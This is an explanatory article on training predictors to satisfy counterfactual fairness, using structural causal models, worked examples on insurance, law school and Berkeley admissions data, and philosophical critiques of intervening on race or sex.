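# Training a predictor to ignore protected attributes with counterfactual samples from a structural causal model

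## Why dropping the protected attribute is not enough, and what the method does instead

In machine learning, a predictor is a function fitted to past records and then applied to new people. It takes what an insurer, bank or university has on file about a person and estimates, for example, how many accidents a driver will have or whether a borrower will repay. Traits that should not influence such an estimate, such as race or sex, are called protected attributes. The field of algorithmic fairness studies how to build predictors free of their influence and how to check predictors for that influence.

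In the usual notation, A is the protected attribute, X the other recorded features, Y the outcome and Ŷ the prediction. The firm trains the predictor on records that include A, X and Y, but for a new person it has only A and X.

Leaving A out of the inputs, an approach called fairness through unawareness, fails because other features correlate with A and carry much of the same information. These features are known as proxies. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) points out that an address often predicts race fairly well, and that a person's vocabulary can reveal gender or upbringing. Features that reveal little individually may reveal a good deal together; *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives browsing history as an example.

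*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) re-analysed 2017 car insurance quotes from 34 Illinois insurers, all for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with a clean record. Only the insurer and the zip code varied. Depending on the insurer, quotes were $34 to $158 a year higher in zip codes where at least half the residents are not white than in white zip codes of similar risk. The comparison is coarse because it adjusts only for the area's average claims cost and whether the area is in Chicago.

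British insurers told their regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, that they do not collect ethnicity data or use it in pricing. Yet in *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, Barakov, Barrett and colleagues found higher premiums in areas with more residents from minority ethnic backgrounds. In Luton the gap was almost £300 before any adjustment. After they accounted for insurers' expected claims costs, the customer's age and a few other factors, only £28 of an average premium of £627 remained unexplained.

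Whether £300 or £28 better measures ethnicity's influence depends on why expected claims differ between areas. One reason Barakov and colleagues mention is that people from minority ethnic backgrounds more often live in cities, where crime is higher and insurers expect to pay out more. If ethnicity affects where people live, adjusting for claims costs removes part of the influence that the adjustment was meant to isolate. Barakov and colleagues call their analysis descriptive, not causal, and a regression of this kind can't determine which figure is better without further assumptions about what causes what.

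A firm could also drop the proxies. According to *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), lenders usually do this once a review has flagged a feature. Dropping proxies makes the predictor less accurate, and it has no natural stopping point because many useful features correlate with race or sex to some degree. The firm would like to keep only the part of each feature that does not come from A. A correct causal model can isolate that part, but correlations alone are not enough.

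### The red car and the vocabulary of causal models

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposed the fairness criterion behind the method. Its simplest example is an insurer that wants to predict accident rates. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to prefer red cars, but the insurer cannot observe aggressiveness. Members of a certain race also prefer red cars, for reasons unrelated to how they drive, and no race is more aggressive or has more accidents than another.

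Let A be 1 for drivers of that race and 0 for everyone else, X a score for how strongly a driver leans towards red cars, U the driver's aggressiveness and Y the accident rate, measured from the average. Invented numbers make the example concrete:

X = 2A + U

Y = 3U

These are structural equations. Each gives a variable as a function of its direct causes, and the equals sign works in one direction only, from the causes on the right to the effect on the left. A structural causal model is a set of such equations, one per variable, together with a probability distribution for the background variables, the unobserved factors that no observed variable in the model causes. U is the background variable that matters here. (A has an equation too, but a trivial one, in which A equals a background factor of its own.)

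The model's causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In the red car example, the graph is A → X ← U → Y. The method assumes that no chain of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. The descendants of A are the variables that A influences, directly or through other variables. Here X is a descendant of A, but U and Y are not.

An intervention replaces the equation for one variable with a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. This differs from selecting people who already have that value. Drivers with a high X have more accidents on average because many of them are aggressive. But if the insurer gave every driver a red car, nobody's accident rate would change, because X does not appear in the equation for Y. A counterfactual applies an intervention to one person. It is the value a variable would have taken for that person if the intervention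 had happened and their background variables had stayed the same.

Nobody can intervene on a person's race, and some statisticians object to treating race as a cause at all. Kusner and colleagues reply that such an intervention is shorthand for several narrower changes, some of which experimenters have made, for example by randomising the names on job applications.

### What happens when the insurer drops race

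Suppose that half the drivers have A = 1, so that Var(A) = 0.25, and that U is independent of A with mean 0 and variance 1. An insurer that follows fairness through unawareness regresses Y on X alone. The slope is

Cov(X, Y) / Var(X) = 3 / (4 × 0.25 + 1) = 1.5.

The prediction is 1.5X − 1.5. Changing A from 0 to 1 while holding a driver's aggressiveness fixed raises X by 2 and the prediction by 3, although the accident rate does not change. Both groups have the same average accident rate, but the insurer overestimates it by 1.5 for drivers with A = 1 and underestimates it by 1.5 for drivers with A = 0. The prediction is also poor, leaving half the variance of Y unexplained.

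If the insurer regresses Y on both X and A, the result is 3X − 6A. Substituting the equation for X gives

3(2A + U) − 6A = 3U.

The term −6A cancels the part of X that came from race. The prediction then depends only on aggressiveness, so changing A does not change it. Kusner and colleagues prove that this holds for any linear model with the red car graph and non-zero coefficients. A predictor may therefore need A as an input to remove its influence. Dropping X along with A would also have removed the influence of race, but every driver would then get the same prediction.

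*Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (2026) also argues that excluding sensitive attributes can make a model less fair as well as less informative. However, antidiscrimination law in fields such as lending recognises the wrong of disparate treatment, which Sharma defines as using demographic information or its proxies to issue decisions. A formula containing −6A openly uses demographic information, so a firm could find it hard to defend even though the sum does not depend on race.

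Ordinary regression on X and A succeeds here only because neither of them affects Y. If discrimination also changed the outcome, so that Y = 3U + 2A, the regression would return 3X − 4A, which equals 3U + 2A and changes by 2 when A changes. Kusner and colleagues give the example of university graduates, where gender discrimination may affect both grades and later success. In another of their examples, X affects Y. A city predicts arrests from neighbourhood, and more heavily policed neighbourhoods have more arrests whether or not their residents break the law more often. In both cases, accurately predicting the recorded outcome brings back the influence of A. The insurer therefore needs a procedure that works out what A has contributed for each person, rather than a regression that only cancels it in some cases.

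### Abduction, action and prediction

The computer scientist Judea Pearl set out a three-step procedure for computing counterfactuals from a structural causal model:

1. **Abduction.** Infer the person's background variables from the person's observed record.
2. **Action.** Replace the equation for A with the chosen value.
3. **Prediction.** Recompute everything downstream of A, keeping the inferred background variables fixed.

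The prediction step is unrelated to the trained predictor Ŷ, despite the similar name. The three steps produce a record called a counterfactual sample.

For a driver with A = 1 and X = 2.5, abduction solves X = 2A + U for U and gives U = 0.5. Action sets A to 0. The prediction step then gives X = 2 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, so the counterfactual sample is A = 0, X = 0.5. The table compares the two predictors on the real record, the counterfactual sample, and a record with A changed to 0 but X left at 2.5.

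| Record | A | X | Prediction from X alone | Prediction from X and A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real driver | 1 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Counterfactual sample | 0 | 0.5 | −0.75 | 1.5 |
| A flipped, X unchanged | 0 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 7.5 |

The last row matters because flipping A is a common way to audit a predictor. *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* infers that the sensitive attribute has little influence on the output if predictions stay the same when the attribute varies. In the red car world, that check gets both predictors wrong. It passes the one that overcharges by race, because A is not among its inputs. It flags the one that depends only on aggressiveness, because the flipped record describes a different driver. Someone with A = 0 and X = 2.5 has U = 2.5, which is five times the original driver's aggressiveness, and should get a higher prediction.

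Abduction gave a single value of U because one equation in one unknown has one solution. Often, several values of U are consistent with the record. Abduction then starts from a prior distribution for U and computes the posterior, which is the distribution of U given the record, so one real record yields a range of counterfactual samples.

A counterfactual sample depends on the structural equations that generate it. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) notes that a different graph, or a different function on the same graph, would give a different value. Data cannot fully determine which equations to use. Loftus and colleagues show that two sets of structural equations can agree on every observation and experiment and still imply different counterfactuals for the same person.

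### Counterfactual fairness

With counterfactuals in hand, the fairness requirement takes one line. Write Ŷ(A←a′) for the prediction that a person would receive after an intervention setting A to a′. Kusner and colleagues define a predictor as counterfactually fair if, for every record X = x, A = a that can occur,

P( Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a ) = P( Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a )

for every prediction y and every other value a′ that A can take. The part after the vertical bar is the same on both sides. It is the person's real record, which supplies the evidence for abduction. Only the intervention differs. In words, a person's prediction must have the same distribution under the actual value of A as under any other value, given the causal model.

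The definition compares distributions because U may remain uncertain after abduction. Kusner and colleagues also consider a stricter version, in which the two predictions must be equal with probability one. A weaker version would require only that intervening on A leave the distribution of predictions across the whole population unchanged. They reject it because a predictor could satisfy it while treating half the people much worse because of A and the other half much better.

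Other well-known fairness criteria need no causal model. Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in each group, P(Ŷ | A = 0) = P(Ŷ | A = 1). It therefore compares different people, whereas counterfactual fairness compares each person with their own counterfactual. How closely the two criteria coincide is disputed. Equality of opportunity requires equal rates of positive predictions among people whose outcome was positive, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1), so it uses the recorded outcome as is, even where discrimination has shaped it.

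A simple way to guarantee counterfactual fairness is to predict only from variables that are neither A nor descendants of A. The value of any such variable W depends only on background variables and on the equations for W and its ancestors. A is not one of those ancestors, since otherwise W would be its descendant. The action step changes only the equation for A, so for any given values of the background variables, W has the same value under A←a as under A←a′. The same is true of any function of several such variables. Both sides of the definition average over the same posterior distribution of U, so the two distributions of the prediction are equal.

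The background variables U are never descendants of A, so any function of U is counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues' training algorithm therefore infers U for each person and fits the predictor to U and the observed features that A does not influence. A predictor can also use descendants of A and still be counterfactually fair. For example, 3X − 6A uses the descendant X, but the influence of A cancels. A constant prediction is also fair but useless, so the criterion must always be paired with a measure of accuracy.

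### From the graph to a tested predictor

The method reaches the same goal through counterfactual samples, and the following sections describe its steps in order. The modeller first draws a causal graph and decides which effects of A the predictor should lose. Real data do not come with coefficients like 2 and 3, so the modeller next fits a generative model, a set of estimated equations or neural networks that can carry out the abduction, action and prediction steps. Running this model on the training data gives every real person at least one counterfactual sample. The modeller then chooses the labels, which takes some care when past discrimination has affected Y, and trains the predictor to keep both its errors on the labels and its prediction gap small. The prediction gap is the average absolute difference between predictions for real records and for their counterfactual samples.

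The red car example illustrates the second goal. Suppose the predictor is cX + dA plus a constant. A real record and its counterfactual sample differ by 1 in A and by 2 in X, in the same direction, so their predictions differ by |2c + d|. If the insurer withholds A, then d is 0 and the predictions match only when c = 0, which means the predictor ignores X too. If the insurer supplies A, the predictions match whenever d = −2c, and of these pairs, c = 3, d = −6 fits the accident rates best.

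After training, the modeller tests the predictor on people outside the training data and measures both its errors and its prediction gap. A small gap means little if the samples were generated from the wrong causal graph. The remaining work is therefore to recompute the samples and predictions under other plausible graphs, bound the harm an omitted common cause could do, and work out what is still possible when nobody knows the graph.

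## Drawing the causal graph and choosing which effects to remove

A wrong arrow in the causal graph can change both the counterfactual samples and the predictions. Algorithms can learn parts of the graph from data, but the modeller has to supply the rest from knowledge of the field. The modeller must decide what the protected attribute A represents, which variables it influences, what is missing from the data, and whether A has affected the outcome itself. The modeller can then choose which of A's effects the predictor should ignore.

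### What A stands for, and what lies behind it

In a hiring model, A could stand for an applicant's race from birth, or for the race that a recruiter infers from the name on a CV. Kusner and colleagues call the second, narrower attribute "race perception". If A is race from birth, neighbourhood, schooling and work history may all descend from it. None of them descends from race perception, because they all came before the recruiter saw the CV. Race from birth captures more of what people usually mean by racial disadvantage, but race perception is easier to test, since an experimenter can change the name and leave the rest of the CV alone.

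A may also have causes of its own. Counterfactual fairness lets a predictor use them because they are not descendants of A. Kusner and colleagues give the example of a mother's race, which is a cause of her child's race. A predictor that used the mother's race to make decisions about the child would satisfy the definition while relying on much the same information as the child's race. Kusner and colleagues think the list of protected attributes is incomplete in such cases, and that it should normally include the causal ancestors of every attribute on it.

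That rule is harder to accept in an example from *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (Chiappa and Isaac, 2019). A is religious belief, and education influences both religious participation and an employer's hiring decision. Religion and hiring are correlated, but the employer looks only at education, and Chiappa and Isaac see no problem with this. If education counted as protected because it is a cause of A, the employer could not use it at all. Loftus and colleagues hold that a common cause of A and the prediction makes the prediction unfair only if that cause itself deserves protection, which fits both examples. They note that other researchers disagree and count such a path as "spurious" discrimination.

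### Which variables descend from A

After choosing A, the modeller considers whether it could influence each of the other columns, directly or through another variable. The Adult dataset, a common test case, has records on 48,842 people and is used to predict whether each earns more than $50,000 a year. In *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, Chiappa and Gillam (2018) take sex as the protected attribute and use essentially the same graph as an earlier study by Nabi and Shpitser. They assume that sex does not affect age or nationality, but that it does affect marital status, education, class of employer, occupation, weekly hours and income, directly or indirectly.

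The order of variables within the affected group also matters. In this graph, marital status influences education, and both influence work. Many people finish their education before they marry, so a modeller could reasonably reverse the arrow between marital status and education. That would change which variables the method recomputes when it corrects marital status.

An association between a variable and the protected attribute does not establish that the variable is a descendant of the attribute. In a dataset that covers only employed people, sex and age will be associated if women and men tend to stop working at different ages, even though neither causes the other.

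### Common causes and people missing from the data

Two variables can also share a cause that nobody recorded. This hidden common cause is drawn as a dashed double-headed arrow between them. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, show how much damage a hidden common cause can do, using the example of an invented system that decides which teachers to fire. A is whether a teacher started the year with a strong or a weak class, and the system should not punish teachers for the class they received. The school's neighbourhood affects both the class and the decision.

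In this example, the system fires 5.8% of teachers with weak classes and 5.8% of those with strong ones, which looks fair, but it fires 25% of teachers who have a weak class in a rich neighbourhood. The overall rate obscures this because there are few such teachers. If every teacher had a weak class, whatever the neighbourhood, the system would fire 13% of them, compared with 4.4% if every teacher had a strong class. An analyst can calculate these two figures from data that include the neighbourhood. Without it, many different pairs of figures would fit the data, so statisticians call the effect unidentifiable.

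Race and sex at birth share few plausible causes with later outcomes, and Kusner and colleagues expect none for demographic attributes in general. Hidden causes more often link two descendants of the protected attribute A, for example when an unrecorded ability raises both an exam score and later grades. The modeller then has to either add the hidden cause to the model as a background variable or accept that some effects cannot be calculated.

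The way people enter a dataset can also mislead. Loftus and colleagues describe police who stop people of one race more often and then record who carries drugs. If the records show more drug possession among that race, race may influence possession. Alternatively, race and some unrecorded factor may both influence whom the police stop, while only the unrecorded factor influences possession. In that case, race and possession are unrelated in the population but associated among the people stopped. Nobody can tell from the police records which causal graph is correct, because the records include only people the police stopped.

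### Whether A has shaped the outcome

The outcome needs the same scrutiny as the inputs. Chiappa and Isaac discuss COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants in US courts for their risk of reoffending. ProPublica found that among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as medium or high risk. The company that makes COMPAS replied that black and white defendants with the same rating reoffended at about the same rate.

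Both sides treated the recorded outcome as an accurate measure of offending. But the records are of arrests or convictions, not offences, so they partly reflect where police patrol. Chiappa and Isaac therefore draw an arrow from race to the recorded outcome, and another path from race through prior arrests. They argue that neither side's criterion is appropriate when the graph contains these paths. A predictor that reproduced the records perfectly would satisfy both criteria and still include the effects of uneven policing.

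A modeller can build a fair predictor even when the graph has an arrow from A to Y. *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a bank making loans. Race may affect who defaults, because of unfair events in people's lives, but the bank can still choose a predictor that race does not affect.

### How much to assume: the law school data

A graph shows which variables influence which, but not by how much or in what form. Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels of assumption, each stronger than the one before, and illustrate them with a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The data include each student's race, sex, law school entrance exam score (LSAT), grade-point average before law school (GPA) and average grade in the first year of law school (FYA). The task is to predict FYA without the influence of race or sex.

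**Level 1** uses only observed variables that do not descend from A. The modeller only needs to know which variables A influences. This would leave age and nationality in the Adult data. It leaves no variables in the law school data, because Kusner and colleagues believe race and sex affect all three scores.

**Level 2** adds hidden causes with a meaning drawn from knowledge of the field. Here the hidden cause is a student's knowledge, K, which is independent of race R and sex S and affects all three scores:

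GPA = b₁ + k₁K + r₁R + s₁S + noise

LSAT ~ Poisson with mean exp(b₂ + k₂K + r₂R + s₂S)

FYA = k₃K + r₃R + s₃S + noise

K has a standard normal distribution, and the lowercase letters are coefficients estimated from the data. Because of the noise, a student's scores do not determine K exactly, so abduction gives a range of plausible values. The predictor uses K in place of the scores.

**Level 3** drops the noise and makes every equation deterministic once the background variables are known. Kusner and colleagues use an additive noise model, in which each score is a function of race and sex plus an error term:

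GPA = b₁ + r₁R + s₁S + e₁

LSAT = b₂ + r₂R + s₂S + e₂

FYA = b₃ + r₃R + s₃S + e₃

The coefficients differ from those at Level 2. The error terms must be independent of race and sex but may be correlated with each other, so the modeller does not need to specify what links a student's GPA and LSAT. To find e₁, the modeller regresses GPA on race and sex and subtracts the fitted value from the student's actual GPA. The same procedure for LSAT gives e₂. The predictor of FYA takes e₁ and e₂ as inputs.

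Kusner and colleagues trained on 80% of the students and measured the error on the rest. The table gives the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual FYA.

| Predictor | Inputs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| All features | Race, sex, GPA, LSAT | 0.873 |
| Without race and sex | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Level 2 | Inferred knowledge K | 0.929 |
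| Level 3 | Error terms e₁ and e₂ | 0.918 |

The Level 3 predictor's error is about 5% higher than that of the predictor with all features, and the Level 2 predictor's is about 6% higher. Level 3 does better because it keeps two numbers per student. Someone with an excellent LSAT and a mediocre GPA has a high e₂ and a low e₁, whereas Level 2 merges the two scores into one uncertain estimate of knowledge. The table omits the error of a constant prediction, which would also be counterfactually fair, so a reader can't tell from these seemingly small increases how much useful information about the students the fair predictors retain.

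The extra accuracy of Level 3 depends on the strong assumption that race causes the whole average difference in GPA between racial groups, after allowing for sex. The GPA equation also makes this effect the same number of grade points for every student in a group. If discrimination hurt strong students more than weak ones, the subtraction would correct some students too much and others too little.

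Kusner and colleagues checked how far the two ordinary predictors departed from counterfactual fairness. They treated the Level 2 model as true, used it to generate students under their actual and altered race or sex, and compared the distributions of predicted FYA. Changing race shifted the predictions of both predictors, though less for the one without race and sex than for the one with all features. Changing sex made little difference to either, because the estimated effects of being male or female were close for GPA (0.93 and 1.06) and equal for LSAT (1.1). A different causal model of the same data could give different results.

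### Berkeley admissions and the effects worth keeping

Counterfactual fairness removes every effect of A, but some effects may seem legitimate. The standard example is graduate admission to the University of California, Berkeley, in autumn 1973. Loftus and colleagues recount that the university admitted about 44.3% of male applicants and 34.6% of female applicants. Yet each department admitted men and women at roughly the same rate. The overall gap arose because more women applied to the most selective departments.

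In a causal graph of admissions, sex influences department choice, which influences admission. Department choice is a mediator, a variable through which the protected attribute affects the outcome. The graph may also have a direct arrow from sex to admission, which would mean that a department treats equally qualified men and women differently. Nearly everyone would want to remove the direct effect from a predictor. Researchers disagree about whether to remove the effect through department choice as well, and some have given more than one answer.

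In 2017, Kusner and colleagues judged the effect through department choice acceptable, reasoning that applicants choose their departments freely. A year later, Loftus and colleagues, largely the same team, quoted the original Berkeley analysis, which said that women were "shunted by their socialisation and education" towards crowded and poorly funded fields. They concluded that one could still judge the outcome unfair, because nobody chooses the society that shapes such decisions. Chiappa and Gillam wrote in 2018 that the effect is not unfair, but Chiappa and Isaac wrote a year later that it could be either fair or unfair. For them, the answer may depend on whose responsibility is in question. A college might fairly reject more women because of the departments they apply to, even if society wronged those women by discouraging them from other fields.

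Part of the disagreement is factual. Chiappa and Isaac describe a college that lowers admission rates in departments *because* women prefer them. The arrow from department to admission would then be unfair, even if women chose freely. A table of admissions by sex and department looks the same whether a department is selective for that reason or because it has few places. Unrecorded aptitude may also influence both department choice and admission. If it does, men and women who apply to the same department may differ in aptitude even if men and women overall do not, and equal admission rates within departments would be weak evidence that departments treat equal applicants equally. An analyst who knew all these facts would still have to decide how far applicants should bear the consequences of choices that their upbringing influenced.

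### Path-specific fairness

Path-specific fairness lets the modeller remove only the effects of the protected attribute A that they judge unfair. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) describes the calculation. The modeller lists the unfair paths from A to the decision, then computes the variables in order from causes to effects, using the altered value of A along the unfair paths and the person's actual value along all the others. If the list contains every path from A, the result is ordinary counterfactual fairness.

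In the simplest case, the allowed mediator keeps its observed value while the method recomputes the other effects of A. Writing D for department choice and d for the department that the applicant actually chose, the requirement is

P( Ŷ(A←a, D←d) = y | X = x, A = a ) = P( Ŷ(A←a′, D←d) = y | X = x, A = a )

for every prediction y and every other value a′. Compared with counterfactual fairness, the only change is the extra intervention that holds D at d.

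Invented numbers show what depends on the choice. Let A be 1 for women and 0 for men, Q an applicant's qualifications, D the competitiveness of the chosen department, U the applicant's other reasons for choosing it, and Y an admission score:

D = 2A + U

Y = Q − D − A

The last term is direct discrimination, which lowers women's scores by one point. A woman with Q = 6 and D = 3 has U = 1 and a score of 6 − 3 − 1 = 2. Her corrected score depends on which effects the modeller removes, even with the same data and equations. If the modeller accepts the effect through department choice, D stays at 3, and removing only the direct effect gives her 6 − 3 = 3. If the modeller rejects it, her department becomes D = 2 × 0 + 1 = 1 and her corrected score is 6 − 1 = 5.

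### Two versions of the definition

The requirement above follows Kusner and colleagues' version, which keeps the observed value of any variable that lies on no unfair path and recomputes all the others. Chiappa and Gillam classify individual arrows rather than whole variables. They set A to a baseline value along the unfair arrows only, and correct each descendant only for the influence of A that reached it through those arrows.

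Sorting by variable and sorting by arrow give different results on the Adult data. Chiappa and Gillam want to remove the direct effect of sex on income and every effect that passes through marital status, but they accept the direct effect of sex on education. Education lies on both a fair and an unfair path, because marital status influences it too. If the modeller sorts by variable, the method recomputes education entirely, including the part the modeller accepts. Sorting by arrow instead recomputes education from the corrected marital status and the person's actual sex. Loftus and colleagues later gave their own definition in terms of arrows, which removes this difference.

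Another difference lies in how each team builds the predictor. Chiappa and Gillam estimate an equation for the outcome with A among its inputs, then feed it the baseline value of A and the corrected descendants. Kusner and Loftus's team fits a new predictor to the recorded outcome, using only inputs that satisfy the definition. In the admissions example, the first approach predicts Q − D. The second may use any function of Q and D, since A can no longer change either. Suppose that half the applicants are women, that U has mean 0 and variance 1, and that Q, U and A are independent. A regression of the recorded score on Q and D then gives

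Ŷ = Q − 1.25D − 0.25.

The extra penalty on competitive departments comes from the direct discrimination. Women apply to those departments more often, so D is partly a proxy for sex. For the woman with Q = 6 and D = 3, this formula predicts 2, the same score as before any correction. The predictor satisfies the path-specific requirement but still reproduces the discrimination. To avoid this, the modeller would also have to correct the admission scores used as labels.

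One weakness of Chiappa and Gillam's approach is that it needs a good estimate of the equation for the outcome. Loftus and colleagues also object that it is unclear in what sense the resulting predictor is the most accurate one possible. The approach needs a baseline as well. For the Adult data the baseline is male, so the correction estimates what a woman's record would have been if she had been a man along the unfair paths.

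Chiappa and Gillam tested their method on a smaller Berkeley dataset of 4,526 applicants, in which 45.5% of men and 30.4% of women were admitted. They altered the admission decisions to add direct discrimination against women and in favour of men. Because the bias affected both sexes, neither could serve as a baseline, so they averaged over the two. A predictor that used both sex and department matched 71.6% of the altered decisions, and one limited to the effect of department matched 67.9%. Their method matched 67.1%, so it removed the added discrimination and lost little of the information in department choice.

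### Can anyone's race or sex change while the person stays the same?

These causal graphs treat race or sex as a variable with arrows leading out of it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this misunderstands what sex is. Causal models assume modularity, which means that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism and changing one leaves the others intact. They think this assumption fails whenever the supposed effects of a trait are part of what the trait is. In their analogy, belief in the resurrection is part of what makes Catholicism what it is, rather than an effect of being Catholic, so it makes little sense to ask what Catholicism would cause without that belief.

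They see department choice at Berkeley the same way. Part of what it means to be a woman in a given society is being expected to study some subjects and not others. If women applied to mathematics as often as men, being a woman would mean something different, so how admissions officers would treat women in that world is weak evidence of whether they discriminate in this one.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also make a moral argument, using the example of an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes. The officer is irrational and perhaps unkind, but the rejection lacks the special wrong of sex discrimination because earlobes play no role in how society treats people. Rejecting women has that special wrong partly because of the wider pattern in how society treats them, which the graph represents as separate, indirect effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that the distinction between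 direct and indirect effects has little moral basis. They propose diagrams of what makes up a social category instead of what it causes.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion by asking which theory of race would allow such an intervention. On one view, races do not exist, so there is nothing to change. On another, race is a product of history and power, and they doubt that anyone can vary race independently of them. The remaining view treats race as a set of inherited bodily traits, which they reject as scientifically outdated.

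Kasirzadeh and Smart also reject Kusner and colleagues' reply that an intervention on race is shorthand for narrower changes. They argue that people disagree about what race is, so "race perception" needs defining just as much as race does. This objection seems too strong for an experiment that changes the names on job applications, which works as long as recruiters respond to the names. But such an experiment supports only an arrow from perceived race to the recruiter's decision. No single change in perception corresponds to the law school model's arrows from race to GPA and LSAT, which reflect years of schooling and family life.

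Loftus and colleagues suggested in 2018 that the counterfactual can compare two hypothetical people who have the same background variables and differ only in A, instead of following one person through a change of race. This avoids the puzzle about personal identity, but it requires the background variables to mean the same thing in both groups. In the law school model, a black student and a white student with the same K must have the same knowledge in a sense that does not already depend on race.

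Kasirzadeh and Smart list ten kinds of assumption that modellers should state openly, including what they take race to be, whom they consulted about it, and what they lose by turning it into a variable. They do not call for a ban on such models. Their objection is most serious for path-specific fairness, which has to separate sex from department choice to keep one effect and remove the other. A modeller who removes every effect of A does not need that separation, because department choice is removed whether it is an effect of sex or a part of it. But that modeller still needs background variables, such as K, that do not depend on A, and the objection applies to those too.

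## Computing one counterfactual sample by hand

Once the modeller has a graph, computing a counterfactual sample takes a set of equations and some arithmetic. Suppose a law school wants to predict applicants' first-year results. For each past student it has the protected attribute A, undergraduate grades G, an entrance test score L and the later result Y. Half the students have A = 1 and half have A = 0. The equations, with invented coefficients, are

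G = 3.2 − 0.4A + u_G

L = 20 − 4A + 5G + u_L

Y = −1.5 − 0.2A + 0.3G + 0.03L + u_Y

Each u is an error term, a background variable that represents everything else affecting that score. The errors have mean zero and are independent of A and of one another, and u_G has a standard deviation of 0.5. This is an additive noise model, like the Level 3 law school model, except that here grades also affect the test score.

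### The three steps for one student

One student has A = 1, G = 3.0, L = 30 and Y = 0.1. Abduction rearranges each equation to solve for its error:

u_G = 3.0 − 3.2 + 0.4 = 0.2

u_L = 30 − 20 + 4 − 5 × 3.0 = −1

u_Y = 0.1 + 1.5 + 0.2 − 0.3 × 3.0 − 0.03 × 30 = 0

The student's grades are 0.2 above 2.8, the average for people with A = 1. The test score is one point lower than the model predicts for someone with A = 1 and those grades, and the later result equals the model's prediction.

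The action step sets A to 0 and leaves the other equations alone. The prediction step then works through them in causal order, using the same three errors:

G = 3.2 + 0.2 = 3.4

L = 20 + 5 × 3.4 − 1 = 36

Y = −1.5 + 0.3 × 3.4 + 0.03 × 36 + 0 = 0.6

G has to be computed before L because the equation for L uses the new value of G. With the old value, L would be 34 instead of 36. L rises by six points in total, four directly from A and two through the higher grades. The later result rises by 0.5, of which 0.2 comes directly from A, 0.12 through grades and 0.18 through the test score.

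The counterfactual sample is therefore A = 0, G = 3.4, L = 36. Whether its training label should be 0.6 or the recorded 0.1 is a separate decision. The school did not need Y to compute the new grades and test score, so it can also compute them for an applicant who has not yet started the course.

*Counterfactually Fair Representation* (Zuo, Khalili and Zhang, 2023) works through a similar law school example and simplifies the result. The intercept and the error are the same in the old and new values, so they cancel, and the new grade equals the old grade plus the effect of changing A. In the example here, every student with A = 1 gains 0.4 grade points and 6 test points in the counterfactual sample. Applying the three steps to that sample, with A set back to 1, returns the original record, which is a useful test for errors in code.

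### Flipping A and leaving the grades alone

A tempting shortcut is to change A to 0 and keep G = 3.0 and L = 30. For each record, the table gives the implied errors and the later result when u_Y = 0.

| Record | A | G | L | u_G | u_L | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real student | 1 | 3.0 | 30 | 0.2 | −1 | 0.1 |
| Counterfactual sample | 0 | 3.4 | 36 | 0.2 | −1 | 0.6 |
| A flipped, scores unchanged | 0 | 3.0 | 30 | −0.2 | −5 | 0.3 |

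As in the red car example, the flipped record describes a different person, here a weaker student. If u_G is normally distributed, the real student's grades are better than those of about 66% of people with A = 1 but only about 34% of people with A = 0. A predictor trained to treat the first and third records alike would learn to ignore the difference between a fairly good student who faced a disadvantage and a fairly weak one who did not.

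The shortcut is correct if A has no effect on grades or test scores. It is also correct if the modeller accepts the effects through grades and test scores and wants to remove only the direct one. In that case, Y rises by 0.2, the direct effect, instead of 0.5.

Mohebbi, Schulte and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Residual Data Augmentation for Regression*, deliberately hold the other features fixed to create extra training data. They slightly change some features of a record, predict the new outcome and add back the prediction error from the original record. In their example, a house's garage finish changes, but its price keeps the effect of a bidding war. A garage finish has little effect on a house's other features, whereas a protected attribute may affect almost everything else in the record.

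### Estimating the coefficients

In practice, the school has to estimate the numbers in the equations from past students. It regresses each variable on its direct causes: G on A, then L on A and G, then Y on A, G and L. The first regression compares the average G of students with A = 0, which is 3.2, with that of students with A = 1, which is 2.8. The intercept is therefore 3.2 and the coefficient is −0.4. Each student's residual, the actual score minus the fitted value, estimates their error, as at Level 3. Zuo and colleagues suggest maximum likelihood, which chooses the coefficients that make the observed data most probable. With independent, normally distributed errors of constant variance, it gives the same coefficients as ordinary least squares.

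Estimates from a small sample are imprecise. With n students split equally between the groups, the standard error of the gap in grades is 1/√n, or 0.05 for 400 students. A 95% confidence interval for the gap is roughly 0.3 to 0.5, so the student's counterfactual grade could be from 3.3 to 3.5. An error in the gap moves every counterfactual grade in the group the same way, so averaging over students does not remove it.

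A poor fit causes a larger error. Mohebbi and colleagues point out that an estimated residual equals the true error term plus any error in the fitted equation. Suppose the school uses a regression with a penalty on large coefficients, a common choice in machine learning, and gets G = 3.05 − 0.1A. The student's residual is then 0.05 and the counterfactual grade is only 3.1. The residual now contains most of the effect of A, and the abduction step carries it over as if it were a characteristic of the student.

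The school can detect this problem by averaging the residuals within each group. With the penalised equation, they average −0.15 for A = 1 and +0.15 for A = 0, when both should be close to zero. The spread of the residuals should also be similar in both groups. Otherwise, a residual of 0.2 would be more unusual in one group than in the other, and carrying it across would not preserve the student's standing.

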